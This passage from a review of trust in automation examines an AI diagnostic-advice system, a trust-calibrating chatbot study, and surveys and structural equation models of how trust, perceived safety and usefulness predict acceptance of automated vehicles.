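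Other algorithms did badly. A decision tree was right only 75% of the time on the bowel data, less often than the doctors alone, though it was the best of the three on the defendant data. A hospital would therefore have to find out which algorithm suits its cases before relying on one.

The 96% may also overstate how well the system would perform on new patients. The data contain 8,619 diagnoses but only 504 videos, so each growth appears about 17 times on average. An algorithm that has already received the reward for one doctor's diagnosis might recognise the same growth when given another doctor's diagnosis. The algorithm also needs prompt results to learn, but in practice the result of each decision might arrive weeks later or not at all.

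No live user saw the system's advice, and the reported gains assume that people would always follow it. But a doctor who distrusts the AI may also distrust a second algorithm that tells them when to trust the first. Henrique and Santos define miscalibration as the difference between the best possible reward and the reward a team earns. When each correct answer earns one point, this is the number of errors, so it would fall if doctors became better at diagnosis, even if their trust in the AI stayed the same.

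### A running test of trust calibration

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates both the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, and responds when the two differ. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps. The trust estimate started from a questionnaire, then depended mostly on whether users accepted each answer and less on their ratings of qualities such as reliability. The trustworthiness estimate started from the language model's score on a general knowledge test. A hidden researcher then raised or lowered it by recording good and bad events, including some the researcher had deliberately caused.

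Both estimates run from 0 to 1. If trust exceeded trustworthiness by more than a set threshold, the chatbot asked the user to check its output carefully, and the plan was to add explanations of its limitations. If trust fell below trustworthiness by more than the threshold, the chatbot told the user that it generally performed well, and the plan was to correct any flaws in its answers. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring, so that the system would respond to the smallest gaps where Ding and colleagues judged the risk to be highest.

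The system set the chatbot's trustworthiness at 0.925, based on the model's score on a general knowledge test, while users' initial trust averaged 0.66. It therefore classified users as undertrusting at the start of all 15 sessions, before they had asked a question. But a general knowledge score is a poor estimate of how well a chatbot will analyse a particular contract, so the users' lower trust may have been more accurate.

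The limits also didn't work as intended. Legal tasks had the strictest limit but the fewest responses, because the gaps there were smaller. The gap was large enough to trigger a response in 64% of legal steps, compared with 69% in hiring and 82% in finance. Overall, the system called for a response in 103 of the 144 steps. Warnings this frequent are easy to ignore. When a warning appeared alone during apparent overtrust, the estimate of the user's trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases.

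Ding and colleagues also conclude that they had chosen the wrong remedy for overtrust. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between users' trust and the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness in all six cases of overtrust where the researcher tried it, while adding an explanation did so in only one of four. But the researcher recorded every correction as a good event, which automatically raised the estimate of trustworthiness. Users' trust rose in three of those six cases, so the gap narrowed mostly because the estimate went up. Correcting an answer is still useful, but these figures are not evidence that it made anyone's trust more accurate.

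Gaps between estimated trust and estimated trustworthiness were harder to interpret because the researcher recorded a flaw before the user saw the answer, while the user's reaction entered the record one step later. In one legal session, a flaw cut estimated trustworthiness to 0.49 while estimated trust remained at 0.88, which the system classed as overtrust. Estimated trust fell to 0.65 at the next step, after the user had rated the flawed answer. Much of the apparent overtrust therefore came from comparing the two estimates before the user could react.

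## How perceived safety, trust and usefulness predict acceptance of automated driving

Most people surveyed about self-driving cars have never ridden in one, so researchers have little behaviour to measure. Instead, they ask whether people would ride in one or buy one, and treat this stated intention as a measure of acceptance. They also ask how useful and safe people think the car would be and how much they would trust it, then work out which answers best predict intention.

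### Levels of driving automation

Researchers usually sort cars by the six levels of automation defined by SAE, a society of automotive engineers, and listed in *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2021). At level 0 the driver does everything, and at level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At level 2 (partial automation) the car controls both, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 (conditional automation) the car drives itself in certain conditions, such as motorway traffic, and the driver can do something else but must take over when the car signals. At level 4 the car can drive without anyone ready to take over in the conditions it was designed for, and at level 5 it can do so anywhere.

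The level of automation determines what a driver has to trust the car to do. At level 2, the car has to stay in its lane while the driver watches. At level 3, it also has to detect when the driver needs to take over and warn them in time.

### The technology acceptance model

Many surveys build on the *technology acceptance model*, which Fred Davis published in 1989 to explain why people use information systems. Dautzenberg and Voß (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for Trust in Automation*, summarise it as a short chain:

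perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use → intention to use → use

Suppose a commuter is considering a car with a level 3 motorway mode. Perceived usefulness is how much they expect to gain from it, perhaps an hour a day to answer email. Perceived ease of use is how easily they expect to switch the mode on and take back control.

A later extension, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, calls usefulness "performance expectancy" and ease of use "effort expectancy". It adds social influence (whether people who matter to the user approve) and facilitating conditions (whether the user has the knowledge and support they need). Its second version also includes enjoyment, price and habit.

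These models don't cover the chance that the technology will injure its user, which is much higher for a car than for a spreadsheet. In 2012, Osswald and colleagues therefore added perceived safety and anxiety to a model for technology in cars. Kenesei, Kökény and colleagues point out in *The central role of trust and perceived risk* that greater safety is one of the most important potential benefits of automated vehicles, yet perceived risk is a key reason people reject them.

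Dautzenberg and Voß find it remarkable that this model and a later one for autonomous vehicles still left out trust, which a 2012 model of automation in general had included. In that earlier model, Ghazizadeh and colleagues proposed that trust affects people's intention to use automation both directly and by making it seem more useful. The effect through usefulness is plausible for the commuter, who will get less email done if they feel they have to keep checking the road.

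Studies have since disagreed about these routes. According to Dautzenberg and Voß, Ghazizadeh and colleagues found the direct effect among commercial drivers but not the indirect effect through usefulness. Hegner and colleagues found both in an online survey about fully automated vehicles. Motamedi and colleagues found only an indirect effect, through perceived safety.

### What a structural equation model estimates

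Most of these researchers used *structural equation models*, which have two parts. The measurement model links people's answers to quantities that no one can observe directly, such as trust. If people tend to answer three questions about trust similarly, the model treats what the answers share as trust and the rest as error. The structural model relates these quantities to one another through paths, drawn as arrows, that the researchers choose.

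Suppose the researchers assume that perceived safety affects trust, and that both affect intention. The software might estimate these paths:

trust = 0.5 × safety + an unexplained part

intention = 0.4 × trust + 0.1 × safety + an unexplained part

Each quantity is measured in standard deviations from its average. If a person's perceived safety is one standard deviation above average, the model predicts that their trust will be 0.5 above average. This adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to their predicted intention. The direct path from safety adds another 0.1, so the total effect of safety is 0.3. With these figures, trust and safety together explain 21% of the variation in intention.

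Researchers decide which way the arrows in the model point, and the software then estimates the path values that best reproduce the pattern in people's answers. A good fit shows that the researchers' assumptions are compatible with those answers, but other assumptions may be just as compatible.

### What the main studies found

In an influential early survey, Choi and Ji (2015) found that usefulness and trust were the main factors determining whether people intended to use autonomous vehicles. People who trusted the vehicles more tended to see them as less risky. Trust was higher among people who considered the vehicles technically competent and transparent. People who were more inclined to seek thrills were not clearly more willing to use them.

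Zhang and colleagues (2019) added initial trust, perceived safety risk and perceived privacy risk to the technology acceptance model. According to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), initial trust was the most important determinant of people's attitude to level 3 vehicles. A 2020 survey of Hong Kong drivers found a similar pattern. Its model explained 68% of the variation in intention, but it also included the system's quality and its compatibility with drivers' needs, so trust accounts for only part of that figure.

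In *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave people a ride in a level 3 vehicle. The ride increased their trust in fully self-driving (level 5) vehicles and made them seem more useful and easier to use. Perceived usefulness, trust and perceived safety all predicted intention to use them. Usefulness and ease of use became better predictors after the ride, perhaps because people had found both hard to judge without experience. But because the ride was in a level 3 vehicle, participants still had to imagine a car with no one ready to take over when they stated their intentions about level 5.

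The largest recent analysis, *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026), covers 18,603 drivers from 17 countries who rated a level 3 car after reading a description of it. Usefulness had the strongest direct path to intention (0.382), followed by social influence (0.331) and enjoyment (0.185). The paths from ease of use (0.054), facilitating conditions (0.028), age, gender and experience with driver assistance were much weaker. The model explained 82.7% of the variation in intention, but it didn't include trust or perceived safety, so it can't show whether usefulness matters more than they do.

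Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker (2025) compared usefulness with trust in *A simple model for complex technology*, a survey of 1,250 Norwegians about small self-driving vehicles that passengers would share with strangers. Only 134 had ridden in a self-driving vehicle. Usefulness was the best predictor of intention to use the vehicles, while trust and comfort with sharing contributed less. Together the three explained more than 80% of the variation in intention.

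*Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who already drove level 2 cars and asked how often they used the automation, rather than whether they intended to use it. Of the 1,137 responses kept, about 640 included answers on trust. Expected benefits, mainly comfort and pleasure, predicted use most strongly (path coefficient 0.31), followed by how well the car kept the driver engaged (0.30) and then trust (0.21). Perceived safety strongly predicted trust (0.69) but had no clear direct path to use (−0.07). Its indirect effect on use, through trust, was therefore about 0.14.

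| | People | Vehicle | Outcome | Strongest direct predictors | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhoff and colleagues | 1,137 drivers, many recruited through Tesla groups | Level 2 | Reported use | Expected benefits, driver engagement, trust | 41% |
| Saravanos | 18,603 drivers in 17 countries | Level 3 | Intention | Usefulness, social influence, enjoyment | 83% |
| Aasvik and colleagues | 1,250 Norwegians | Shared self-driving vehicles | Intention | Usefulness, trust | Over 80% |

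The model of reported use explains about half as much variation as the two models of intention. Frequency of use also depends on factors the survey did not cover, such as how often a person drives on motorways, whereas intention is another opinion given on the same questionnaire. A model that explains much of the variation in intention may therefore not predict what people do. Patton found that even trust and observed use of automation are only weakly related.

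Reviews confirm that several beliefs are associated with acceptance, but they don't establish which matters most. *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles*, a meta-analysis of 35 articles, found that usefulness, ease of use, social norms and trust all correlated with intention to use the vehicles. Thrill-seeking did too, unlike in Choi and Ji's survey. People who knew more about automated vehicles were less willing to use them. Aasvik and colleagues cite another meta-analysis in which trust and usefulness correlated about equally with intention.

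Chen, Slade and colleagues (2025) combined a meta-analysis with interviews and identified influences on acceptance that the standard models omit, including a feeling of losing personal control. That feeling could lower acceptance even among people who think the car would drive well. The researchers conclude that both usefulness and trust need to be redefined for automated vehicles.

### Why the strongest predictor varies

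A path coefficient measures what one predictor adds once the others are in the model, so it depends on which others are included. When Nordhoff and colleagues predicted use from only trust and perceived safety, the coefficient for trust was 0.69. It fell to 0.21 when they added expected benefits, driver engagement and doing other things while driving. Both models explained 41.3% of the variation in use. The new predictors mostly accounted for variation that trust had already explained, which suggests that the same drivers tended to score high on all of them.

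When two predictors are closely related, small differences in their correlations with the outcome can decide which one appears stronger. For example, if usefulness and trust correlate at 0.90 with each other, and at 0.80 and 0.78 with intention, their path coefficients will be about 0.52 and 0.32, so usefulness will look much more important. If the two correlations with intention were swapped, trust would have the larger coefficient. In a survey of 300 people, chance typically moves a correlation of this size by about 0.02, which is as large as the difference between the two correlations in this example.

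The ranking also depends on whether researchers report direct or total effects. In Saravanos's analysis, usefulness had the strongest direct effect, but social influence had by far the largest total effect (0.825, compared with 0.382 for usefulness). More than half of the total for social influence is indirect and depends on the assumption that other people's approval makes a car seem more useful, enjoyable and easy to use. People who already like the idea of an automated car may instead assume that their friends would approve, in which case the true total effect of social influence is smaller.

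A model's estimate of the effect of trust includes part of the effect of usefulness if the model assumes that trust makes a car seem useful, but not if it treats the two as separate predictors. This may help explain why Aasvik and colleagues found a weaker role for trust than Zhang and colleagues did. The studies also differed in their outcomes, as Zhang and colleagues' result is about people's attitude to automated vehicles rather than their intention to use them.

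Acceptance also depends on the kind of vehicle and the alternatives to it. In a Greek study of automated public transport, enjoyment was the strongest predictor of intention, and ease of use had no clear effect. Passengers have little to operate, so ease of use may hardly differ between vehicles. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* notes that surveys ask whether automated vehicles would save time or improve mobility, but not whether local human drivers have become dangerous. Someone afraid of other drivers could find an automated car useful for a reason these questions don't cover.

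Price becomes important when people choose how to make a specific trip. In *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), Cai and Wang surveyed 336 people, nearly all from Wuhan, China, where Baidu runs a large driverless taxi service. About 60% had used it. Respondents ranked four ways of making each of ten trips. For one 4.7 km evening trip, the driverless taxi took 19 minutes and cost 10.42 yuan, while an ordinary taxi took 18 minutes and cost 12 yuan.

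In Cai and Wang's study, sensitivity to cost and general intention to use the service best predicted how often people chose the driverless taxi. Trust was less prominent, but they combined it with support for government policy in a single factor, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of trust. The choices were also hypothetical, although the prices and times came from real services. Most surveys of intention don't give a price, so respondents can imagine a car they could afford.

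### Whether trust or perceived safety comes first

Nordhoff and colleagues describe some models in which trust affects how safe passengers feel in an automated car, and others in which feeling safe affects trust. Xu and colleagues assumed that trust affects perceived safety. Zhang and colleagues treated perceived safety risk as one of the causes of trust, and in the model by Zoellick and colleagues (2019), perceived safety leads to trust, which leads to acceptance. Nordhoff and colleagues also placed perceived safety before trust in their own model. *A priori acceptance of automated rideshare services*, a survey of 580 people, uses the opposite order, with greater trust leading to lower perceived safety risk and then to stronger intention to use the services.

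Whether trust comes before perceived safety or after it may depend on a person's experience with automated cars. Someone who has never been in one has no past rides to judge by, so their trust in its maker may shape how safe they expect to feel. A regular user has felt calm or alarmed on many journeys, and these feelings may shape their trust. Trust and perceived safety could also reinforce each other, as trust and use do in Lee and See's loop.

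A survey that questions people only once can't show which of these orders is correct. In the earlier example, the paths of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 imply correlations of 0.5 between safety and trust, 0.45 between trust and intention, and 0.3 between safety and intention. Reversing the arrow between safety and trust while keeping all three path values gives the same correlations.

A third model, in which trust and perceived safety have no effect, fits the answers as well as the other two. In this model, trust, perceived safety and intention are related only through a general liking for automated cars, which correlates at about 0.87 with trust, 0.58 with perceived safety and 0.52 with intention. The three models differ in what they predict would happen if someone changed people's trust or perceived safety.

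| Total effect on intention | Safety affects trust | Trust affects safety | General liking affects all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of trust | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Of perceived safety | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

A carmaker deciding whether to spend money on making passengers feel safer would need to know which model is right. If perceived safety affects trust, the spending would raise acceptance three times as much as if trust affects perceived safety. If both only reflect a general liking for automated driving, the spending would not raise acceptance.

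The third model is a serious possibility. Aasvik and colleagues tested a version in which trust, usefulness and social comfort all reflect a general acceptance factor, and this factor predicted intention with a path coefficient of 0.962. They preferred the version with separate predictors because it did slightly better on one statistical test (p = 0.025). But with 1,250 people such a test can detect very small differences, and the four other measures of fit were the same for both versions. They suggest that people with little experience of automated vehicles may have only a general opinion of them. More experienced users might then distinguish better between trust, safety and usefulness.

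### How overlapping questions inflate the paths

Path coefficients can also be too high because questions meant to measure different things overlap. Aasvik and colleagues measured usefulness partly by asking whether "this type of vehicle can be useful to me", and intention partly by asking whether people would start using the service once it was available. Anyone who plans to use the service will probably call it useful, so a strong path between the two may show only that people answer similar questions consistently.

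Saravanos measured the overlap by comparing correlations between questions on different scales with correlations between questions on the same scale. A ratio of 1 would mean the answers give no evidence that the two scales are separate. The ratio was 0.966 for usefulness and intention, 0.950 for social influence and intention, and 0.924 for enjoyment and intention, all above a common limit of 0.90. Saravanos therefore warns against reading much into small differences between the paths. The 82.7% is also less impressive given this overlap, since much of it may come from asking similar questions twice.

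Trust and perceived safety are especially easy to confuse. Nordhoff and colleagues originally included the statement "I entrust the safety of a close relative to my partly automated car" as a measure of perceived safety, though it could equally measure trust. They dropped it because the answers did not fit closely enough with the rest of the scale. Feng and colleagues surveyed 277 Chinese drivers about when they would take over from a level 3 car. The survey included a single question about trust in the safety of automated driving, and drivers who trusted it less were more inclined to take over. But the question combines trust and perceived safety, so the answers can't show which of them matters.

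Even a little overlap between two scales can greatly increase the correlation between them. Suppose the true correlation between trust and perceived safety is 0.5, but a quarter of the trust scale measures perceived safety. With no other errors, the observed correlation would be 0.69. A structural equation model would not correct this, because it removes random error in the answers but not overlap in what the scales measure.

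Correcting for random error also makes paths larger than the correlations between people's raw scores. Nordhoff and colleagues report a correlation of 0.45 between the trust and safety scales, compared with a path of 0.69. Given how consistently people answered each scale, the correction would raise 0.45 to about 0.6. It is legitimate when the scales measure different things, but it magnifies any overlap in what they measure along with the real relationship. Nordhoff and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it hard to distinguish trust from perceived safety in a survey.

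Nordhoff and colleagues' final safety scale measured whether drivers felt safe, relaxed or anxious, while two of their three trust questions were about particular abilities, such as keeping the car centred in its lane. The path from safety to trust may therefore partly reflect how feelings relate to judgements of performance. *Road tests of self-driving vehicles* (2019), another field study, found that feelings influenced intentions more than reasoned judgements did. That fits poorly with the lack of a direct path from perceived safety to use in Nordhoff and colleagues' survey, though the survey was about cars that people already drove and the 2019 study was about future vehicles.

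### What experiments could show

An experiment can test whether trust affects perceived safety or the reverse by changing one and measuring the other. This is difficult because many changes affect both or neither. The ride in Xu and colleagues' study raised trust, usefulness and ease of use together, so it can't show which of them made people more willing to use a self-driving vehicle. In *Explaining acceptance and acceptability of connected automated vehicles*, Post, Ünal and colleagues (2025) varied the complexity of traffic in a simulated drive. Contrary to their expectations, this changed neither perceived safety nor how trustworthy people found the vehicle, so the experiment couldn't show how one affects the other.

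Aasvik and colleagues tried to change trust, usefulness and social comfort separately by randomly varying three short texts about the shared vehicles. The text meant to increase trust described the vehicles as thoroughly tested and approved by the authorities. The usefulness text described fast journeys, affordable tickets and flexible pick-up points. The social comfort text compared the vehicles to small buses and mentioned an easy way to report feeling unsafe.

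Only the text on trust had a statistically significant effect, raising trust by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Intention did not clearly differ between people who had read all three persuasive texts and those who had read none (307 people in total). This is weak evidence against an effect of trust on intention. If the path from trust to intention were 0.4, such a small rise in trust would raise intention by only 0.04 standard deviations, far too little to detect in a sample of this size.

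A stronger experiment could give people repeated rides and vary two things independently. Half the passengers could ride in a car that brakes gently and keeps a long distance from the vehicle ahead, which should make them feel safer. Half of each group could also learn about the car's good record on similar roads, which should raise their trust. If feeling safe leads people to trust the car, the gentle ride should also raise trust, while the record should have little effect on how safe people feel. If trust makes people feel safe instead, learning about the record should increase both, and the gentle ride should have little effect on trust. If each change raised both, perceived safety and trust might influence each other.

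The results would still need careful interpretation, because passengers might take gentle braking as a sign of competence and trust the car more, regardless of how safe they felt. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing several different changes and measuring trust and perceived safety after each ride. Nordhoff and colleagues also recommend tracking both over time and under different driving conditions, and adding measures such as heart rate, gaze and how often drivers intervene.

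The experiment would have to change trust much more than a short text does. If it raised trust by half a standard deviation and the standardized path coefficient from trust to intention were 0.4, intention would rise by 0.2 standard deviations. A comparison of two groups of about 400 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

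## How people use and judge automated vehicles on the road

Many more people say they would try a driverless taxi than have ridden in one where they are available. In July 2025, the Marist Poll found that 45% of 1,542 US adults were likely or very likely to try one. In May 2026, 19% of the 1,112 US citizens in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) believed driverless taxis operated in their city or town, and about one in six of them had ridden in one. In Los Angeles County, where driverless taxis operate, 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used one, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

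These figures come from different people, so they don't show that anyone failed to act on an intention. Some residents rarely take taxis, and others may be waiting for a lower price. A better test would be to ask people before a service opens whether they intend to use it, and then record who rides.

### Drivers of partially automated cars

Drivers who already have level 2 cars, which they must supervise, can report how they use the automation rather than how they intend to use it. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers…* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2023) analysed questionnaires that 628 such drivers completed between November 2020 and January 2021. The researchers recruited them at Tesla charging stations in the Netherlands, through Tesla clubs and social media, and among Toyota employees. About 81% were men, and 81% used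 the automation at least once a week.

The 2023 study's questions overlap so much with those in the team's 2021 survey that the two studies may include some of the same drivers. Expected benefits were the strongest predictor of use in the earlier analysis, but trust was the only clear predictor in the 2023 one.

| | Simple correlation with use | Path to use in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | 0.386 | 0.065 |
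| Trust | 0.361 | 0.435 |
| Perceived safety | 0.340 | 0.020 |

The simple correlations are almost equal, with the one for benefits slightly the highest. The path coefficients differ because the three beliefs are closely related, which also makes each coefficient very uncertain. The coefficient for trust was significant at the 5% level but not at 1%, so its 95% confidence interval is at least as wide as 0.10 to 0.77.

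The study supports the idea that the beliefs that predict intention to use are also associated with actual use, but it can't establish which belief matters most. The model explained 31% of the variation in use. Frequent use may have built trust, rather than trust leading to frequent use.

### Driver traits and system performance

Nordhoff and colleagues then added drivers' characteristics and their ratings of how well the car performed.

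| | Path to trust | Path to perceived safety |
|---|---|---|
| Car detects lane markings | 0.383 | 0.220 |
| Car accelerates and brakes smoothly | 0.325 | 0.268 |
| Car detects the vehicle ahead | 0.124 | −0.006 (not significant) |
| Neuroticism (a tendency to be nervous) | −0.181 | −0.412 |
| Being male | 0.072 (not significant) | 0.235 |
| Distance driven in the past year | 0.131 | −0.004 (not significant) |

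Age, education and extraversion had no clear effect on either trust or perceived safety. Smoothness and lane detection mattered for both, which suggests that carmakers could change both by improving the car. But drivers rated their own cars' performance, and those who already trusted their cars may have been generous.

Some of the strongest paths also connect scales with similar questions. The neuroticism scale covered getting nervous easily and staying relaxed under stress, and the perceived safety scale covered feeling relaxed or anxious in the car. A driver who agrees that the car detects lane markings will probably also say they trust it to stay in its lane.

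Drivers who had been in accidents that injured someone trusted the automation more (path coefficient 0.257). Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that these drivers appreciate its safety benefits. However, only about 7% of the sample, or some 43 people, had been in such an accident. The coefficient for accidents that set off an airbag, which are often the same accidents, was negative but not significant.

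This larger model fit the answers poorly. One standard index of fit was 0.828, below the researchers' own minimum of 0.90, so the model's results are better treated as leads for further research than as firm estimates.

### More use and more dangerous use

A driver who uses level 2 automation more often doesn't necessarily use it more dangerously. Someone who uses it for four hours a week and looks away from the road for 2% of that time leaves it unsupervised for almost five minutes, while someone who uses it for only one hour a week might look away for 10% of that time, or six minutes.

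Nordhoff and colleagues measured secondary tasks separately from use. In their first model, drivers with more trust reported doing more secondary tasks (path coefficient 0.309), while perceived safety made no clear difference. For the larger model, which adds drivers' traits and the car's performance, the paper prints two values for the path from trust, 0.309 and −0.044. Only −0.044 is compatible with the 1.3% of variation in secondary tasks that the paper reports this model explained, so the relationship may disappear once those factors are included. Even the simple correlation between trust and secondary tasks was only 0.182, or about 3% of the variation.

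The scale is also a crude measure of danger. It consisted of two questions about "other activities", which could mean talking to a passenger or reading a book. The researchers asked separately about texting, watching videos and sleeping, but did not use those answers in this part of the model. Nordhoff and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may have played down risky habits.

Most drivers (76%) said they switched the automation off when they did not trust it, but only 22% said they did so when they noticed they were getting sleepy. This is worrying because level 2 automation needs an awake driver to supervise it, even though lane-keeping might help a sleepy driver who would otherwise drift off the road.

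Drivers who trusted the automation more were less likely to switch it off because they found it unnecessary (−0.253) or distracting (−0.174). Nordhoff and colleagues think these drivers may know better when to use it. They may instead just leave it on, and the questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't record road conditions.

### Supervision and experience

Nordhoff and colleagues summarise studies with conflicting results on whether experience raises trust. In a 2018 study by Francesca Walker and colleagues, drivers trusted level 2 cars less after driving them on the road. In a 2021 study by Barbara Metz and colleagues, people who repeatedly used automated motorway driving came to trust it more and feel safer. They also spent more time on secondary tasks and less time watching the road.

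Both results could be right. People may notice unexpected weaknesses on a first drive, but after many uneventful drives they may come to believe that they no longer need to watch. Watching less is dangerous at level 2, though it may be acceptable at level 3.

Uneventful driving is weak evidence that a car needs no supervision. If a level 2 car would crash once every 10,000 miles on average without a driver to correct it, about 37% of drivers would cover their first 10,000 miles without having to prevent a crash. They would have good reason to think the car usually drives well, but if they stopped watching, it would be far more dangerous than a human driver.

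In interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Nordhoff and colleagues linked overtrust to drivers taking their eyes off the road, manipulating the steering wheel and falling asleep. Interviews can show that such behaviour occurs, but researchers would need to record drivers' gaze over months, starting with their first trip, to measure how common it is and how soon it begins.

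### People who have ridden in driverless cars

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one than people who have not. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 40% of past riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). In a survey of 8,567 US adults from February and March 2026, 72% of past riders said they would be somewhat or very comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of others (Batur and Pendyala, *America meets the self-driving car*).

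Batur and Pendyala conclude that experience with automated vehicles strongly shapes attitudes toward them, but people chose whether to ride, and some groups were more likely to do so than others. About 13% of people aged 25 to 44 had taken a ride, compared with 1% of those aged 65 or older. The share was 18% among people with graduate degrees and 3% among those with some college education.

Self-selection could explain the whole gap in comfort between people who had ridden and people who hadn't. About 7% of adults in the survey had ridden, and 25% were comfortable riding alone. Even if no ride had changed anyone's mind, the same gap would appear if about 20% of the comfortable people and just under 3% of the rest had taken one.

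Mistaken answers could instead make the gap look too small. *I have been in a driverless car… probably!* (Moran, 2026) reports that 11.5% of UK adults said they had been in an automated vehicle, but only 6% had. If half of Pew's riders were similarly mistaken, and those people were no more comfortable than others who had never ridden, 75% of the real riders would be extremely or very comfortable. Americans may make this mistake less often, because driverless taxis already carry passengers in several US cities.

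Comparing places avoids part of the selection problem, since residents don't decide where a company launches its service. In InsideEVs' *How America feels about robotaxis*, 56% of women in areas served by the driverless taxi company Waymo were more concerned about the safety of automated vehicles than about harassment or assault by human drivers, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. In FOX 4's *Poll* (2026), 36% of people in Austin considered automated vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston.

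Companies may launch automated vehicle services first in cities whose residents already like new technology, so greater trust in those cities may not result from the service. Researchers could reduce this problem by questioning the same people before and after a launch and comparing them with residents of a city still waiting for the service. Measuring people just before and after a ride, as Xu and colleagues did with a level 3 car, also shows change more directly, but only among people willing to ride.

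Batur and Pendyala found that people who had ridden in automated vehicles were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transport, but just as likely to want a way to take over manually if something went wrong.

### Public opinion in 2026

Most people have never ridden in a driverless car, and most are uneasy about doing so. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. YouGov surveyed London residents for the Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026).

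| Survey | People and dates | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bautista and colleagues | About 42,000 adults in 29 countries, late 2022 to early 2026 | How comfortable would you be in a driverless car, from 0 to 10? | 57% answered 0 to 3 |
| Bishop | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car? | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
| YouGov | 1,112 US citizens, May 2026 | How safe would you feel as a passenger in a driverless car? | 61% unsafe, 29% safe |
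| GLA | 1,053 Londoners, June 2026 | Do you support or oppose driverless taxis in London, in principle? | 42% oppose, 29% support |

YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars…* (November 2026) found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. But Bautista and colleagues found that differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes to AI, including driverless cars, so nationality is a poor guide to any one person's view.

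*Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that job losses are British people's greatest fear about the technology. But when Londoners could choose up to three concerns in the GLA poll, fewer chose job losses (25%) than the vehicle's ability to handle unexpected situations (48%) or the risk of collisions (41%).

According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners feel uncomfortable with these cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as cars driven by people.

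In October, *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported some signs that Americans are becoming more open to driverless cars. The share who told YouGov they would feel safe as a passenger rose from 25% in September 2025 to 29% in May 2026. Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that during 2026, Americans' impression of Waymo worsened but more of them considered using it. This may be because Waymo expanded to more cities, which would make it a realistic option for more people whether or not they liked the company.

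### Perceived and measured safety

In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 65% of Americans thought a car with an average human driver was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7% thought the driverless car was safer. To tell whether the majority is right, researchers need crash rates per mile for both kinds of car on similar roads, using the same definition of a crash. A company may record every scrape, while human drivers often don't report theirs, so comparing the number of recorded crashes could make driverless cars look worse than they are.

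Serious crashes are also rare, so their rates are hard to compare. Suppose human drivers cause one injury crash per million miles and one death per 100 million miles. If driverless cars covered 100 million miles with 50 injury crashes and no deaths, their injury crash rate would clearly be lower than that of human drivers, who would cause 100 such crashes over the same distance. But having no deaths would still be compatible with a death rate up to three times the human one.

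Most people could be right to prefer their own driving even if driverless cars clearly crashed less often than the average driver. In a YouGov survey, 72% of respondents thought a car they drove themselves would be safer than a driverless car. Some of them surely overrate themselves. But if a tenth of drivers caused half of all crashes and everyone drove the same distance, the other 90% would crash only 56% as often as the average driver. A driverless car that crashed 30% less often than average would then be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than that 90%.

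YouGov also asked about driverless cars in general, while a crash rate describes particular cars in particular places. Someone in a snowy town may reasonably doubt that a good record in Phoenix would hold there. To measure calibration, researchers could describe a specific service and ask people how many crashes they expect per million miles. Asking how comfortable people feel can't replace this question, because someone may accept that a car is safe but still dislike giving up control.

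China Daily's *Survey reveals smart mobility trust gap* (2026) describes an August report by Economist Enterprise, supported by the brake manufacturer Brembo, based on a survey of 5,135 road users and 1,022 transport professionals in ten markets. In China, 94% of road users felt safe in their everyday travel, and their confidence was 80 percentage points higher than the professionals' assessment of safety. This gap doesn't show whether trust in driverless cars is well calibrated, because the road users were describing everyday travel of every kind and the professionals' assessment is an opinion rather than a crash rate.

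The professionals' other answers suggest that people can trust one type of automation too little and another too much. Across the ten markets, 30% of the professionals thought misunderstanding or misuse of driver-assistance systems was the leading cause of road safety problems, and two-thirds believed that some carmakers' advertising overstated what these systems could do. A campaign to raise trust in "self-driving cars" might therefore help people who trust well-tested driverless taxis too little, but also encourage owners of level 2 cars to stop watching the road.

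## Trust in route guidance and ship navigation systems

A navigation system recommends a route, but a person does the driving and can decline any turn. Its advice is harder to judge than an automated car's steering. A driver can see the car drift out of its lane, but someone who follows a detour rarely finds out how long the usual road would have taken.

Suppose a navigation system recommends the valley road and predicts a 40-minute drive, but the drive takes 48 minutes. If rain had slowed the motorway to 60 minutes, the recommendation still saved 12 minutes. The driver may nevertheless conclude that the system was wrong, because the driver noticed only the 8-minute delay.

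### Trust without proof

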